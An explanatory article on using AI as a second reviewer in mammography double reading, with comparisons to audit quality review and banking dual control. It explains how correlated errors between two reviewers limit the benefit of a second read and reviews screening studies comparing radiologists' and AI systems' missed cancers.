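# AI as the second reviewer in mammography double reading, financial audit and banking dual control

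## Why some decisions are given to two independent reviewers

Some organisations in breast cancer screening, financial audit and banking do not let one person take certain decisions alone. One person judges the case, and a second person judges it again or checks the first judgment before the organisation acts. The reasons are similar in all three fields. A competent person working alone will make some mistakes, and a second person may notice them.

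In double reading, two readers each judge the same mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, before the screening service decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. "Reader" is the usual word for a person or system that judges a medical image. Suppose a 56-year-old woman with no symptoms has a routine mammogram. One specialist finds nothing, but a second notices a small cluster of white specks. Two senior colleagues then look at the specks together and decide to call her back.

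In an audit, an accounting firm checks whether a company's accounts are sound. Suppose the audit team accepts a manufacturer's claim that its unsold stock is worth £40 million. Before the firm issues its report, a partner from outside the team reviews the team's main judgments, asks how the team tested the £40 million figure, and withholds approval until she is satisfied with the answer. Auditors call this an engagement quality review.

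A payment goes through a simpler check. One employee enters a transfer of £80,000 to a supplier, and a different employee must compare the payee, account number and amount with the invoice before releasing the money. Banks call this rule four-eyes control, dual control or maker-checker.

A second mammogram reader can judge the images without knowing what the first reader concluded, while a second auditor or bank employee normally sees the first person's conclusion because their job is to check it. Screening judgments can also be compared with later outcomes, since cancers that both readers missed tend to be discovered eventually. Mammography is therefore the best of the three settings for studying whether two judgments are independent.

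A second reviewer may catch something the first one missed or remove a false alarm the first one raised. Other benefits have little to do with accuracy. An employee who wants to send company money to his own account needs an accomplice if somebody else must release the payment. Two people also share responsibility for a decision that turns out badly. Most of what follows concerns misses and false alarms, which researchers can count. Deterrence and responsibility come up again in the discussions of banking and the law.

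### From the image to the result

England has a typical double-reading workflow. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a national programme that invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. A radiographer usually takes four images, two of each breast. A first reader, who may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially trained radiographer, compares them with the woman's earlier mammograms and records either a normal result or a recommendation to recall her for further tests. The national guidance for image reading, *Breast screening*, which the health service last updated in March 2024, requires every reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year.

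A second reader then judges the same images. The guidance makes this second read mandatory but lets services choose whether it is blinded. In blinded reading, the second reader does not see the first reader's opinion before giving their own. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* that the reporting software shows "Entered" where the first opinion would appear. A determined reader could still look for it in the paper notes, though few would have the time.

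If both readers record a normal result, the woman usually returns to routine screening. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, also called consensus discussion, where a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 33 used a group and 13 used a single third reader. The woman should have her result within two weeks of the screen.

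Arbitrators mostly see cases that at least one reader has flagged, and they decide which of those women need to come back. They cannot find a cancer that both readers passed over. Arbitration can therefore raise specificity (the share of cancer-free cases that the readers do not flag) but not sensitivity (the share of cancers that they do flag). Because so few women at any one screen have cancer, a fall of one percentage point in specificity means about 100 more false alarms for every 10,000 women.

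Recalled women go to an assessment clinic for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. About four in five do not have cancer. Cooper and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women. The centres recalled 45,768 of them and found cancer in 9,656.

Missed cancers take longer to show up. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one, often because the woman has noticed a lump. Both readers overlooked some of these cancers on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards. In Cooper and colleagues' study, 2,070 of the women who were not recalled had an interval cancer within three years, about one for every five cancers that screening found.

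Estimates of sensitivity depend heavily on how long researchers wait and which cancers they count. Cooper and colleagues counted screen-detected and interval cancers and estimated the sensitivity of English double reading at a little over 82%. Warren and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening round, three years later, and their figure for two human readers with arbitration was 48.0%. Much of that gap arises because the second study counted more cancers that the readers could in theory have found.

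### Where programmes differ

The English rules leave some choices to each service. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues collected records of women screened at five NHS services in 2015 and 2016, and found that the services used three different workflows (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

| Service | Second reader | Cases that go to arbitration | Women whose case went to arbitration | Women recalled |
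|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unblinded | Disagreements | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | Unblinded | Every case that either reader flags | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | Unblinded | Disagreements | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 4 | Blinded | Disagreements | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 | Unblinded | Every case that either reader flags | 5.6% | 3.3% |

The national guidance strongly advises services with high recall rates to arbitrate every recall until the rate comes down. A service may therefore have adopted that rule because it was already recalling too many women, so the last column does not reliably show the effect of each rule.

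The evidence for blinding is better. Cooper and colleagues compared 43 centres, of which 23 worked unblinded, 14 worked blinded, and 6 did some of each. They estimated that, for a woman at her first screen, a second reader would agree with a first reader's recommendation to recall her 74.7% of the time when that opinion was visible and 69.8% of the time when it was hidden. If the first reader had found nothing, the second reader would recommend recall about 2.3% of the time in either case. So second readers seem to be influenced more by a colleague's recommendation to recall than by a colleague's finding of nothing.

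In a service that arbitrates only disagreements, if the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, she goes to the clinic without anyone else looking at her images. Centres with unblinded reading recalled slightly more women after arbitration, 4.16% against 3.96%, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Some of the difference in recall probably reflects the centres themselves, because first readers, who had no earlier opinion to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blinded.

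A reviewer who can see a machine's opinion is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's answer despite their own evidence against it, or to stop looking because the machine found nothing.

Other countries vary more widely. In the United States, one reader usually judges each mammogram. In the Spanish city of Córdoba, two readers judge each mammogram without arbitration, and the service recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*. Radiologists in the Capital Region of Denmark record their readings independently, according to *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018). European guidelines used to recommend blinding, but Cooper and colleagues note that the latest version recommends it only for research.

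Consensus meetings can dismiss most of the cases that readers flag. In the Oslo trial analysed in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, each woman's images had four separate readings, two of ordinary mammograms and two of a three-dimensional version. At least one reading was positive for 3,794 of 24,301 women. The consensus meeting dismissed three quarters of those and recalled 938.

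### What the second reader adds

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, measured the second reader's contribution among 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Of every 10,000 women, the first reader recommended recall for 476. Adding those flagged only by the second reader brought the total to 619. Arbitration then cut it to 408, fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled. Screening found about 88 cancers, including about 8 in women whom only the second reader had flagged.

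The English pair therefore both catches misses and removes false alarms, but removing false alarms takes a further decision on the cases where the two readers disagree. In the Netherlands, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, looked at 99,013 screens and added the second radiologist's recalls to the first's, without that further decision. The second radiologist found 82 more cancers but raised 530 more false alarms, and the recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, accordingly sort the evidence by the version of double reading that each study used.

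The gain from a second reader is fairly consistent, given how much the practice varies. In the English data, the second reader alone flagged 8.9% of the cancers found. The Royal College of Radiologists' audit guide, *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, advises British centres to expect that for about 10% of their cancers, one reader will see the cancer and the other will miss it. The figure was higher in a Spanish programme, where 31 of 148 cancers were found only after consensus or arbitration, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, though these numbers are small.

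The English result is less clear-cut than it looks, for two reasons. The first readers knew that a colleague would also read each mammogram, and they might have been more careful, or quicker to recall women, if they had been reading alone. The extra cancers were also milder on average. Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, made up 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader flagged, against 22.0% of the rest, and the invasive ones were smaller. Catching a cancer that early may save a life, but it may also lead to treatment for something that would never have harmed the woman. Specialists still disagree about how many of the cancers found only by the second reader would have been harmless.

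### Why screening services are considering AI

Double reading takes a second specialist's time for every woman screened, and nearly all of these women are healthy. Britain carries out more than two million screening mammograms a year, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Each reader in England must report at least 4,000 screening cases a year, so two million second reads equal the minimum annual workload of 500 readers.

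Those people are hard to find. Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, and give a forecast of 40% by 2028. The Royal College of Radiologists' newer *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. These figures cover all of radiology, and some mammogram readers are radiographers, so they measure the pressure on breast screening only indirectly. They still explain why a service would closely examine any task it performs twice.

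AI has not relieved the pressure so far. More than half of British radiology departments use it to help interpret images, and nearly three quarters of those told the college that it had no effect on their workload. This is unsurprising if a radiologist still reads every image. An AI that replaced one of the two readers could reduce the workload, because it would remove a human read.

Instead of replacing a human reader with AI, a service can use it for triage, where the AI's score determines how many humans read a case, or for decision support, where a human sees the AI's marks or score while deciding. All three uses rely on a score for how suspicious the images look. Wherever the AI has to give a yes or no, someone must also choose a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold flags more cancers but also more healthy women, so the service can choose how readily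 the AI flags cases.

An accurate AI could still make a poor second reader. Of the 88 cancers in the group of 10,000 women, the first reader had already flagged about 80, and the second reader found the other 8. An AI that matched the average radiologist overall but missed those 8 would add nothing to the pair's cancer detection, and this would not show in its own accuracy figures. A slightly less accurate AI that caught all 8 would be a good second reader. Auditors and banks face the same difficulty with less data to resolve it. They and the screening services need to know whether replacing one of two human reviewers with an AI keeps the benefit of having two.

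## How to measure whether two reviewers make the same errors

Two mammogram readers who each miss one cancer in five might miss different cancers or the same ones, and their individual accuracy figures would not show which.

Call the share of cancers that the first reader misses p₁ and the share that the second reader misses p₂. The share that both miss is then:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

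The product p₁ × p₂ is the share they would both miss if their errors were independent, meaning that a miss by one reader made a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. The covariance is the difference between that figure and the real one. Its possible size depends on the miss rates, so statisticians often convert it into a correlation coefficient called phi:

phi = covariance ÷ √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

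Phi measures error correlation, or how much more often two reviewers fail on the same case than they would if their errors were independent. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two readers miss exactly the same cancers.

If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 4% of cancers (0.2 × 0.2). If phi, the correlation between their errors, is 0.5, the covariance adds 8% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), so both will miss 12%. One reader alone finds 80% of cancers. If the service recalls every woman whom either reader flags, the pair finds 96% when their errors are independent but only 88% when phi is 0.5. The second reader therefore adds 16 percentage points of sensitivity in the first case and 8 in the second, despite being equally accurate in both. The same arithmetic applies to two auditors who each overlook 20% of the serious errors in a set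 of accounts.

Phi is harder to interpret when one reviewer is better than the other. If the first reader misses 20% of cancers, the second misses 10%, and the first also misses every cancer the second misses, phi is only 0.67, even though the overlap is as large as those miss rates allow. The share of the first reader's misses that the second catches is easier to interpret. If both readers miss 20% of cancers, that share is 80% when their errors are independent and 40% when phi is 0.5.

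### Difficult cases and copied answers

Two readers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. Suppose half of all cancers are easy and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader misses 35%. Each reader then misses 20% overall. Both readers miss 0.05 × 0.05 of the easy cancers and 0.35 × 0.35 of the hard ones, or 6.25% of all cancers. Multiplying their overall miss rates (0.20 × 0.20) would give only 4%.

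*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) covers this problem for medical tests in general. If a hidden characteristic of the patient affects the sensitivity of both tests, their errors correlate. The paper concludes that ignoring this correlation usually biases a study's estimates only slightly, even when the characteristic has a moderate effect. The consequences are larger for a double check. In the example, phi is only 0.14, but the number of cancers that both readers miss is over 50% higher than it would be if their errors were independent.

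The correlation is much higher when the difference in difficulty between easy and hard cases is larger. If each reader independently misses 6% of the easier four fifths of cancers and 77% of the remaining fifth, both readers miss the same cancer in about 12% of cases, as in the example where phi was 0.5. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that one reader copied the other.

Software engineers met the same difficulty. They sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions will fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that this makes a system more reliable, but no agreement on how much, because nobody can safely assume that the versions fail independently.

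Differences in difficulty can also help a pair. If the second reader found the first reader's hard cancers easy, and vice versa, they would both miss only 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%, of cancers, which is fewer than if their errors were independent. This is a good theoretical reason to pair a person with a machine, but only measurements of real readers and systems can show whether it happens.

Two readers can also make the same error because one sees the other's answer and is influenced by it. Hiding the first answer prevents this, but it doesn't prevent both readers from missing a tumour because it is faint. In Cooper and colleagues' comparison of English centres, seeing the first reader's recommendation to recall a woman at her first screen added only about 5 percentage points to an agreement rate of about 70%, so most of the agreement came from the images.

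The first reader's influence is harmful if the second reader passes over a cancer because the first found nothing. Cooper and colleagues saw no sign of this. Estimated sensitivity was 82.4% when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision and 82.6% when not.

### A reader with a computer aid

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to older mammography software, which marked suspicious features on the image but left the decision to the reader. The paper considers two models.

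In their "parallel" model, the reader and the software search the image separately, and the reader then judges everything that she noticed or the software marked. The pair misses a cancer if the reader doesn't notice it and the software doesn't mark it, or if the reader wrongly dismisses it afterwards. The chance of the first failure follows the covariance formula above. Strigini and colleagues doubted that real readers work like this. A reader who expects the software to mark things may search differently, and may judge a marked spot differently from one she found herself. An observer also cannot separate her noticing from her judging.

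Their "sequential" model makes no assumption about how the software affects the reader. It uses two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers that the software has marked and one for cancers that it has not:

P(reader misses) = P(marked) × P(reader misses, if marked) + P(unmarked) × P(reader misses, if unmarked)

The paper gives an invented but realistic example in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. Among the easy cancers, the software fails to mark 7%, and the reader misses 14% of those it marks and 18% of those it doesn't. Among the difficult cancers, the software fails to mark 41%, and the reader misses 40% of those it marks and 90% of those it doesn't. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers.

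Suppose engineers could make the software fail a tenth as often, but only on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Improving it on the easy cancers would reduce the share of all cancers that the reader misses from 18.9% to 18.7%, because she finds most of the easy ones anyway. Improving it on the difficult cancers would reduce her misses to 17.1%, although only a tenth of cancers are difficult. Even if the software marked every cancer, she would still miss 16.6% because she would dismiss some of the marked ones. These figures hold only if her habits stay the same, and Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as the software improves.

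The paper also defines an index, t, as the gap between the reader's two miss rates. It is 4 percentage points for the easy cancers and 50 for the difficult ones. A large gap may mean that the reader depends on the software, but it could also occur if the reader ignored every mark, because the "difficult" group might itself include some cancers that both reader and software tend to notice and others that both tend to overlook. Routine records may not be detailed enough to separate these explanations. Experiments that vary what the reader sees can do so more directly.

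### Three ways to combine two opinions

The joint miss rate equals the pair's miss rate only if the service recalls every woman either reader flags. A service could instead recall only the women both readers flag, or send disagreements to arbitration. The table applies each rule to two readers who each miss 20% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women. It assumes arbitrators decide 80% of disputed cases correctly and phi is the same for misses and false alarms.

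| Rule | Cancers missed, phi = 0 | Cancers missed, phi = 0.5 | Healthy women recalled, phi = 0 | Healthy women recalled, phi = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Recall if either flags | 4% | 12% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Recall if both flag | 36% | 28% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 10.4% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

If either reader can trigger a recall, correlated errors mean more missed cancers but fewer false alarms, because the readers' false alarms overlap too. If a recall requires both readers to agree, the effects are reversed. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the same pattern in veterinary testing, where correlation reduces sensitivity when either test can flag a case and specificity when both must. With arbitration, correlated errors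 lead to more missed cancers and more false alarms, because arbitrators can correct only the errors on which the readers disagree, and readers with correlated errors disagree less often when one of them is wrong.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rules with data from 401,682 women at 22 centres where the second reader was blinded. Both readers flagged 3.2% of the women, and at least one reader flagged 6.7%. The centres recalled 4.0% after arbitration.

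By the end of the next screening round, 6,856 of these women had a cancer diagnosis. Both readers had flagged 3,251 of them, and at least one reader had flagged 3,931. The original screen led to a diagnosis in 3,539 of those 3,931. The other 392 either were not recalled after arbitration or had tests that found no cancer, and some of their tumours may have appeared only later.

The choice of rule matters just as much when one reader is an AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) attributes the varying recall rates of such pairs to the arbitration rules and the AI's threshold.

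### Why agreement scores do not answer the question

Researchers often report how frequently two readers agree. In Quinn and colleagues' data, the readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screen and 97.2% at later screens. Nearly all of this agreement concerns healthy women whose images look normal. Suppose two readers screen 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and each reader misses 20 cancers. If both readers miss the same 12 cancers rather than the same 4, their overall agreement rises by only 0.16 percentage points.

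Cohen's kappa is a common attempt to correct for agreement by luck. It starts from the agreement that two readers would reach if each flagged women at random at their usual rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how common flags are. At later screens, the English readers agreed on 97.4% of women without cancer and 90.2% of women with cancer, yet kappa was only 0.51 for women without cancer, compared with 0.80 for women with cancer. Relying on kappa would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that readers agree less about women without cancer. Quinn and colleagues call kappa inappropriate for screening and recommend raw agreement or two adjusted measures instead.

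Those measures are better for comparing how consistently readers work, which was the study's purpose, but they do not measure shared errors. One of them, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the raw agreement, minus one. All of them count two readers as agreeing when both miss the same cancer.

Kappa is more useful if researchers calculate it only for women with cancer. It is then almost equal to phi when the two readers have similar miss rates, and both are about 0.80 in the English data. A study of two reviewers should publish four counts for the cases with a problem: both flagged, only the first flagged, only the second flagged, and neither flagged. It should publish the same four counts for the cases without a problem. Others can then work out the effect of either simple rule and how many disputes would go to arbitration.

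In the English counts, false alarms overlap as well. Both readers flagged the same 2.4% of the women who had no cancer diagnosis. If their false alarms had been independent, both would have flagged the same woman in only about 0.17% of these cases.

### Cancers that both readers miss

If both readers miss a cancer, nobody finds out until the woman develops symptoms or has her next screen. Statisticians call this incomplete verification. A study that counts only the cancers found at screening will record no joint misses, however many there were.

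Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women screened in Norway, where two radiologists score each mammogram independently. Any score above "normal" counts as a flag and sends the case to a consensus meeting. Their counts give very different values of phi depending on which cancers are included. The values below assume the two radiologists missed cancers equally often.

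| Cancers included | Number | Neither radiologist flagged | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 3,024 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Also interval cancers within two years | 3,935 | 735 | 0.5 |
| Also cancers found at the next screen | 5,951 | 2,385 | 0.6 |

Based on the original screen alone, the two radiologists appear to miss the same cancers slightly less often than they would if their errors were independent. Two years of follow-up revealed 735 cancers that neither had flagged. Each radiologist had missed about 29% of the cancers known by then, so if their errors were independent, both would have missed about 8%, but both missed 19%.

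Longer follow-up has the opposite effect and makes readers' errors look more alike than they are, because every reader "misses" a cancer that was not yet visible. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which specialists who knew where the tumour later appeared could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier images. If only a quarter of the 735 were visible, phi would fall from 0.5 to about 0.2. The English figure of 0.80 is probably also inflated, because it includes cancers found up to three years later.

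No single number describes how much two human readers' errors overlap. To find out whether a human's and an AI's errors overlap less than two humans' errors do, a researcher must compare the pairs on the same women, with the same follow-up.

Follow-up also reveals mistakes made in the consensus meeting. In Norway, the meeting had dismissed a flag from at least one radiologist in 117 of the 911 interval cancers and 277 of the 2,016 cancers found at the next screen. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women whose flags were dismissed as for women neither radiologist had flagged. The meeting had therefore lost some of the benefit of the second reader, though the later tumour was not necessarily in the place that had been flagged.

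### What a second human reader adds

An AI that replaces a human reader has to match what that person would have contributed. The Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* gives perhaps the most useful figures, because the readers were blinded and the researchers followed the women for about two years. The first radiologist found 616 of the 866 cancers known by the end of follow-up, a sensitivity of 71%. Adding the second radiologist raised sensitivity to 81%.

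The second radiologist therefore caught 82 of the 250 cancers the first had missed, or about a third. A reader with the same 71% sensitivity and independent errors would have caught about 178 of them. Part of the shortfall must come from interval cancers that nobody could have seen at the time.

Other studies found smaller gains. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, another Dutch study, the radiologists discussed their disagreements and were not always blinded. Double reading found 37 more cancers and raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of those 37 cancers, so much of the benefit depended on who the second reader was.

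The Spanish study *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that sensitivity rose from 87.8% with single reading to 94.8% with double reading. Including all the interval cancers it lists would give about 84% and 90%, still a gain of roughly seven points. The study was too small to show a clear difference in the cancer detection rate.

Blinding may account for some of the variation. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch comparison in which the service recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged. Sensitivity was 83.1% with blinded reading and 75.5% without it. When a third radiologist later judged the disputed cases as an arbitrator would have, sensitivity fell to 76% and 72.7%, and the recall rate for blinded reading fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. Arbitration thus removed many of the extra recalls but also much of the advantage of blinding. This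 may help explain why sensitivity did not differ between blinded and unblinded reading in English centres, which arbitrate disagreements.

An AI can catch more of the first reader's misses by using a lower threshold, so a fair comparison has to count false alarms too. To match the second radiologist in the Dutch blinded study, an AI would need to catch at least 82 of the first radiologist's 250 misses while adding no more than 530 false alarms among the 99,013 screens.

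## Whether radiologists and AI miss the same cancers

Radiologists and AI systems miss many of the same cancers, but each also finds some that the other misses. The best evidence comes from running an AI on old mammograms and comparing its flags with what the radiologists recorded at the time. The AI and the radiologists could not have influenced each other, and later medical records show which women had cancer.

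*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI with radiologists on 249,402 screens from the Region of Southern Denmark. Two radiologists had read each mammogram blinded, and a third had settled disagreements. The researchers counted 2,033 cancers, found either at screening or within the next two years. They set the AI's threshold so that it would find the same share of cancers as the average first reader. The AI flagged 1,292 cancers and the first readers flagged 1,291, but they disagreed on about 467 cancers (23% of the total), split almost evenly between those flagged only by the AI and those flagged only by the first readers.

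These figures are enough to estimate phi. The AI and the first reader each missed about 36.5% of cancers, so if their errors were independent, both would have missed 13.3% (0.365 × 0.365). In fact both missed about 508 cancers, or 25.0%. The covariance is the difference, 11.7%, which gives:

phi = 0.117 ÷ (0.365 × 0.635) ≈ 0.50

The AI flagged about 234 of the 742 cancers that the first reader missed, or 32%. An equally accurate AI whose errors were independent of the reader's would have flagged about 472.

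For the same screens, Kühl and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the service recalled about 1,504 women with cancer, about 371 of them after arbitration. Both radiologists must have flagged nearly all of the other 1,133. The second readers flagged about 1,378 cancers in total, so they caught about 245, or 33%, of the cancers that the first readers had missed. Phi for the two radiologists is about 0.56.

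The AI caught about as many of the first reader's misses as a second radiologist did. It raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 97.5% against the second radiologists' 98.0%, but it was being compared with experienced readers. Radiologists with at least ten years' experience did 68% of the second readings and only 12% of the first.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the AI. When only the second radiologist flagged a cancer, arbitration could send the woman for tests, and the cancer was then recorded. Nobody was sent for tests because the AI had flagged her, so a cancer that only the AI flagged counted only if it came to light within two years.

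### Google's system in five NHS services

In the largest British study, Kelly and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, ran version 1.2 of the company's mammography AI on the screening mammograms of 115,973 women from the five NHS services described earlier. They followed the women for longer, 39 months, which was enough to include the next three-yearly screen. By then, 2,001 of the women had been diagnosed with cancer. The original screen had found 876 of those cancers, the next screen found 789, and the other 336 were interval cancers.

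The AI flagged 9.33 women with cancer per 1,000 screened, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. Its sensitivity was 54.1% against 43.7%, and its specificity was 94.3% against 95.2%. In total, it flagged about 208 more women with cancer and about 1,000 more without. The researchers chose thresholds that favoured sensitivity, so the AI's lead in detection comes partly from flagging more women overall. These rates also include women whose cancer was not diagnosed until later, and no doctor acted on the AI's flags.

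The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screen, 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of those found at the next screen. It missed about 76 cancers that the services had found at the original screen and flagged about 282 that were found only later.

Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. The human-AI pair detected 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had detected. The first reader was the same in both pairs, so the second human had caught those 40 and the AI had not.

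Of the 40 cancers lost, 35 (88%) were high-risk, as were 215 (93%) of the 231 gained. According to the study, using the AI may therefore shift detection slightly towards more dangerous cancers. But its definition of high risk includes every invasive cancer as well as high-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and the difference in percentages could easily be chance when one group has only 40 cases. The clearer result is that the pair would gain almost six cancers for each one it lost. However, a service that made this change would miss some dangerous cancers that it catches now, even though it would catch more cancers overall.

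In this simulation, "detected" means only that a cancer would have reached arbitration or the assessment clinic, where someone could still have dismissed it.

### How the overlap compares across studies

Two smaller studies allow the same calculation for different groups of women. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) covers women attending their first screen at an Australian service, where two radiologists read independently. Three experienced radiologists later re-examined the images of women whose invasive cancers were found after the screen, looking for signs of the tumour. Leaving out cancers with no visible sign allows a fairer comparison of what the radiologists and the AI overlooked.

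The other study, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, covers 454 South Korean women who had already had cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. Many also had ultrasound scans, which can reveal a cancer the mammogram missed before it causes symptoms. But these women were under surveillance, and their doctors sometimes read the mammogram together with the ultrasound, so the result may not apply to ordinary screening.

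In the table, the "first" reviewer is always human. The Danish counts are estimates from rounded percentages.

| Pair compared | Both found | First only | Second only | Neither | Phi | Share of first's misses that second found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: first and second radiologist | 1,133 | 158 | 245 | 497 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Denmark: first radiologist and AI | 1,058 | 233 | 234 | 508 | 0.50 | 32% |
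| England: screening service and AI | 800 | 76 | 282 | 843 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Australia: screening service and AI, visible invasive cancers | 51 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 62% |
| South Korea: radiologists and AI, cancer survivors | 205 | 38 | 66 | 145 | 0.54 | 31% |

Only the two Danish rows compare a human pair with a human-AI pair on the same women. The other rows differ in too many ways to rank the AI systems by them. In the English and Australian rows, the human side is the final result of two readers and arbitration, which is harder to improve on than a single reader. The longer English follow-up also inflates phi by adding cancers that were not yet visible at screening.

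The Australian figure is mostly free of that problem, but it is based on only 13 cancers that the radiologists missed. The reviewers judged five of these misses to be clear mistakes, and the AI had given all five cancers its highest score, which it gave to about one woman in ten. It gave that score to only one of the 15 cancers for which the reviewers could find no earlier sign, about what chance would produce. In this small sample, most of the extra cancers the AI flagged were ones that a person could have seen.

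### Which cancers each one misses

AI systems tend to find more interval cancers than a single radiologist does, but fewer of the cancers detected at screening. In Kühl and colleagues' data, the AI flagged 22.6% of interval cancers and the first reader 7.0%. For screen-detected cancers, the figures were 79.1% and 84.9%. In a companion Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the AI also found 100 more interval cancers and 100 fewer screen-detected ones than the first reader, but it flagged 48% more women.

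A cancer counts as screen-detected if radiologists acted on it and as an interval cancer if they didn't. Any new reader whose errors differed from theirs would therefore do relatively better on the interval cancers and relatively worse on the screen-detected ones, so a relatively better AI result on interval cancers doesn't mean that they are a type of tumour that suits AI.

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 and the human readers had missed 11. Fourteen radiologists from nine countries then described each tumour without knowing whether the AI or the human readers had missed it. The median size was 9.0 mm for the cancers that the AI missed and 21.0 mm for those that the human readers missed.

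The radiologists also chose "no visible lesion" in 29% of their readings of the AI's misses and 16% of their readings of the human misses. They reported suspicious calcium deposits about twice as often in the human misses as in the AI's (29% against 14%), but that difference was not statistically significant. They often disagreed about what they saw.

Such a study can suggest what to look for but can't show how often each kind of error occurs. It left out every cancer that the radiologists and the AI both found or both missed, so nobody can calculate phi from it. A cancer counted as missed by humans if even one reader missed it, even when other readers had seen it. Ten of the 11 human misses came from one hospital in Padua, and van Winkel and colleagues couldn't explain why.

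Which cancers the AI misses also depends on the threshold for flagging a mammogram. Van Winkel and colleagues counted any score above 10% as a flag, whereas Kühl and colleagues, using software from the same company, required a score of almost 80%. The AI had therefore rated the 15 cancers it missed in van Winkel's study as close to normal. A service using a higher threshold would also miss cancers that the AI rated as more suspicious.

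The size difference also appears in the Danish data. The AI flagged 61.6% of cancers up to 10 mm, while the first reader flagged 69.4%. For cancers between 21 and 50 mm, the AI flagged 56.5% and the first reader 46.2%. However, the AI's advantage on the larger tumours came only from interval cancers, which had time to grow between the screen and the diagnosis. Van Winkel and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the tumours on the mammograms.

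Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested five radiologists and a different AI on images that included 95 cancers. The AI missed eight cancers, which averaged 10.4 mm, and seven of them appeared as a mass, or distinct lump. Fifteen cancers, averaging 16.2 mm, were each missed by at least one radiologist. Six of these were lobular cancers, which begin in the milk-producing glands and made up only 16% of the whole set. Four of the 15 showed up only as an area denser than its surroundings. The AI missed no cancers of that kind, but about a third of its false marks were on such areas. Because the study compared five radiologists with one AI, the two sets of missed cancers are weak evidence of how often each type of reader fails.

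### Why the errors differ and why they overlap

A radiologist who overlooks a large tumour may have had a lapse of attention. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the human readers more often failed to notice a cancer, while the AI more often detected something but scored it too low. An AI applies the same calculation to the last image of the day as to the first, so it should catch some of what a tired or hurried person misses. But if the AI scores cancers with a certain appearance too low, it will do so in every clinic that uses that version, whereas one radiologist's blind spot affects only the women whose images that radiologist reads.

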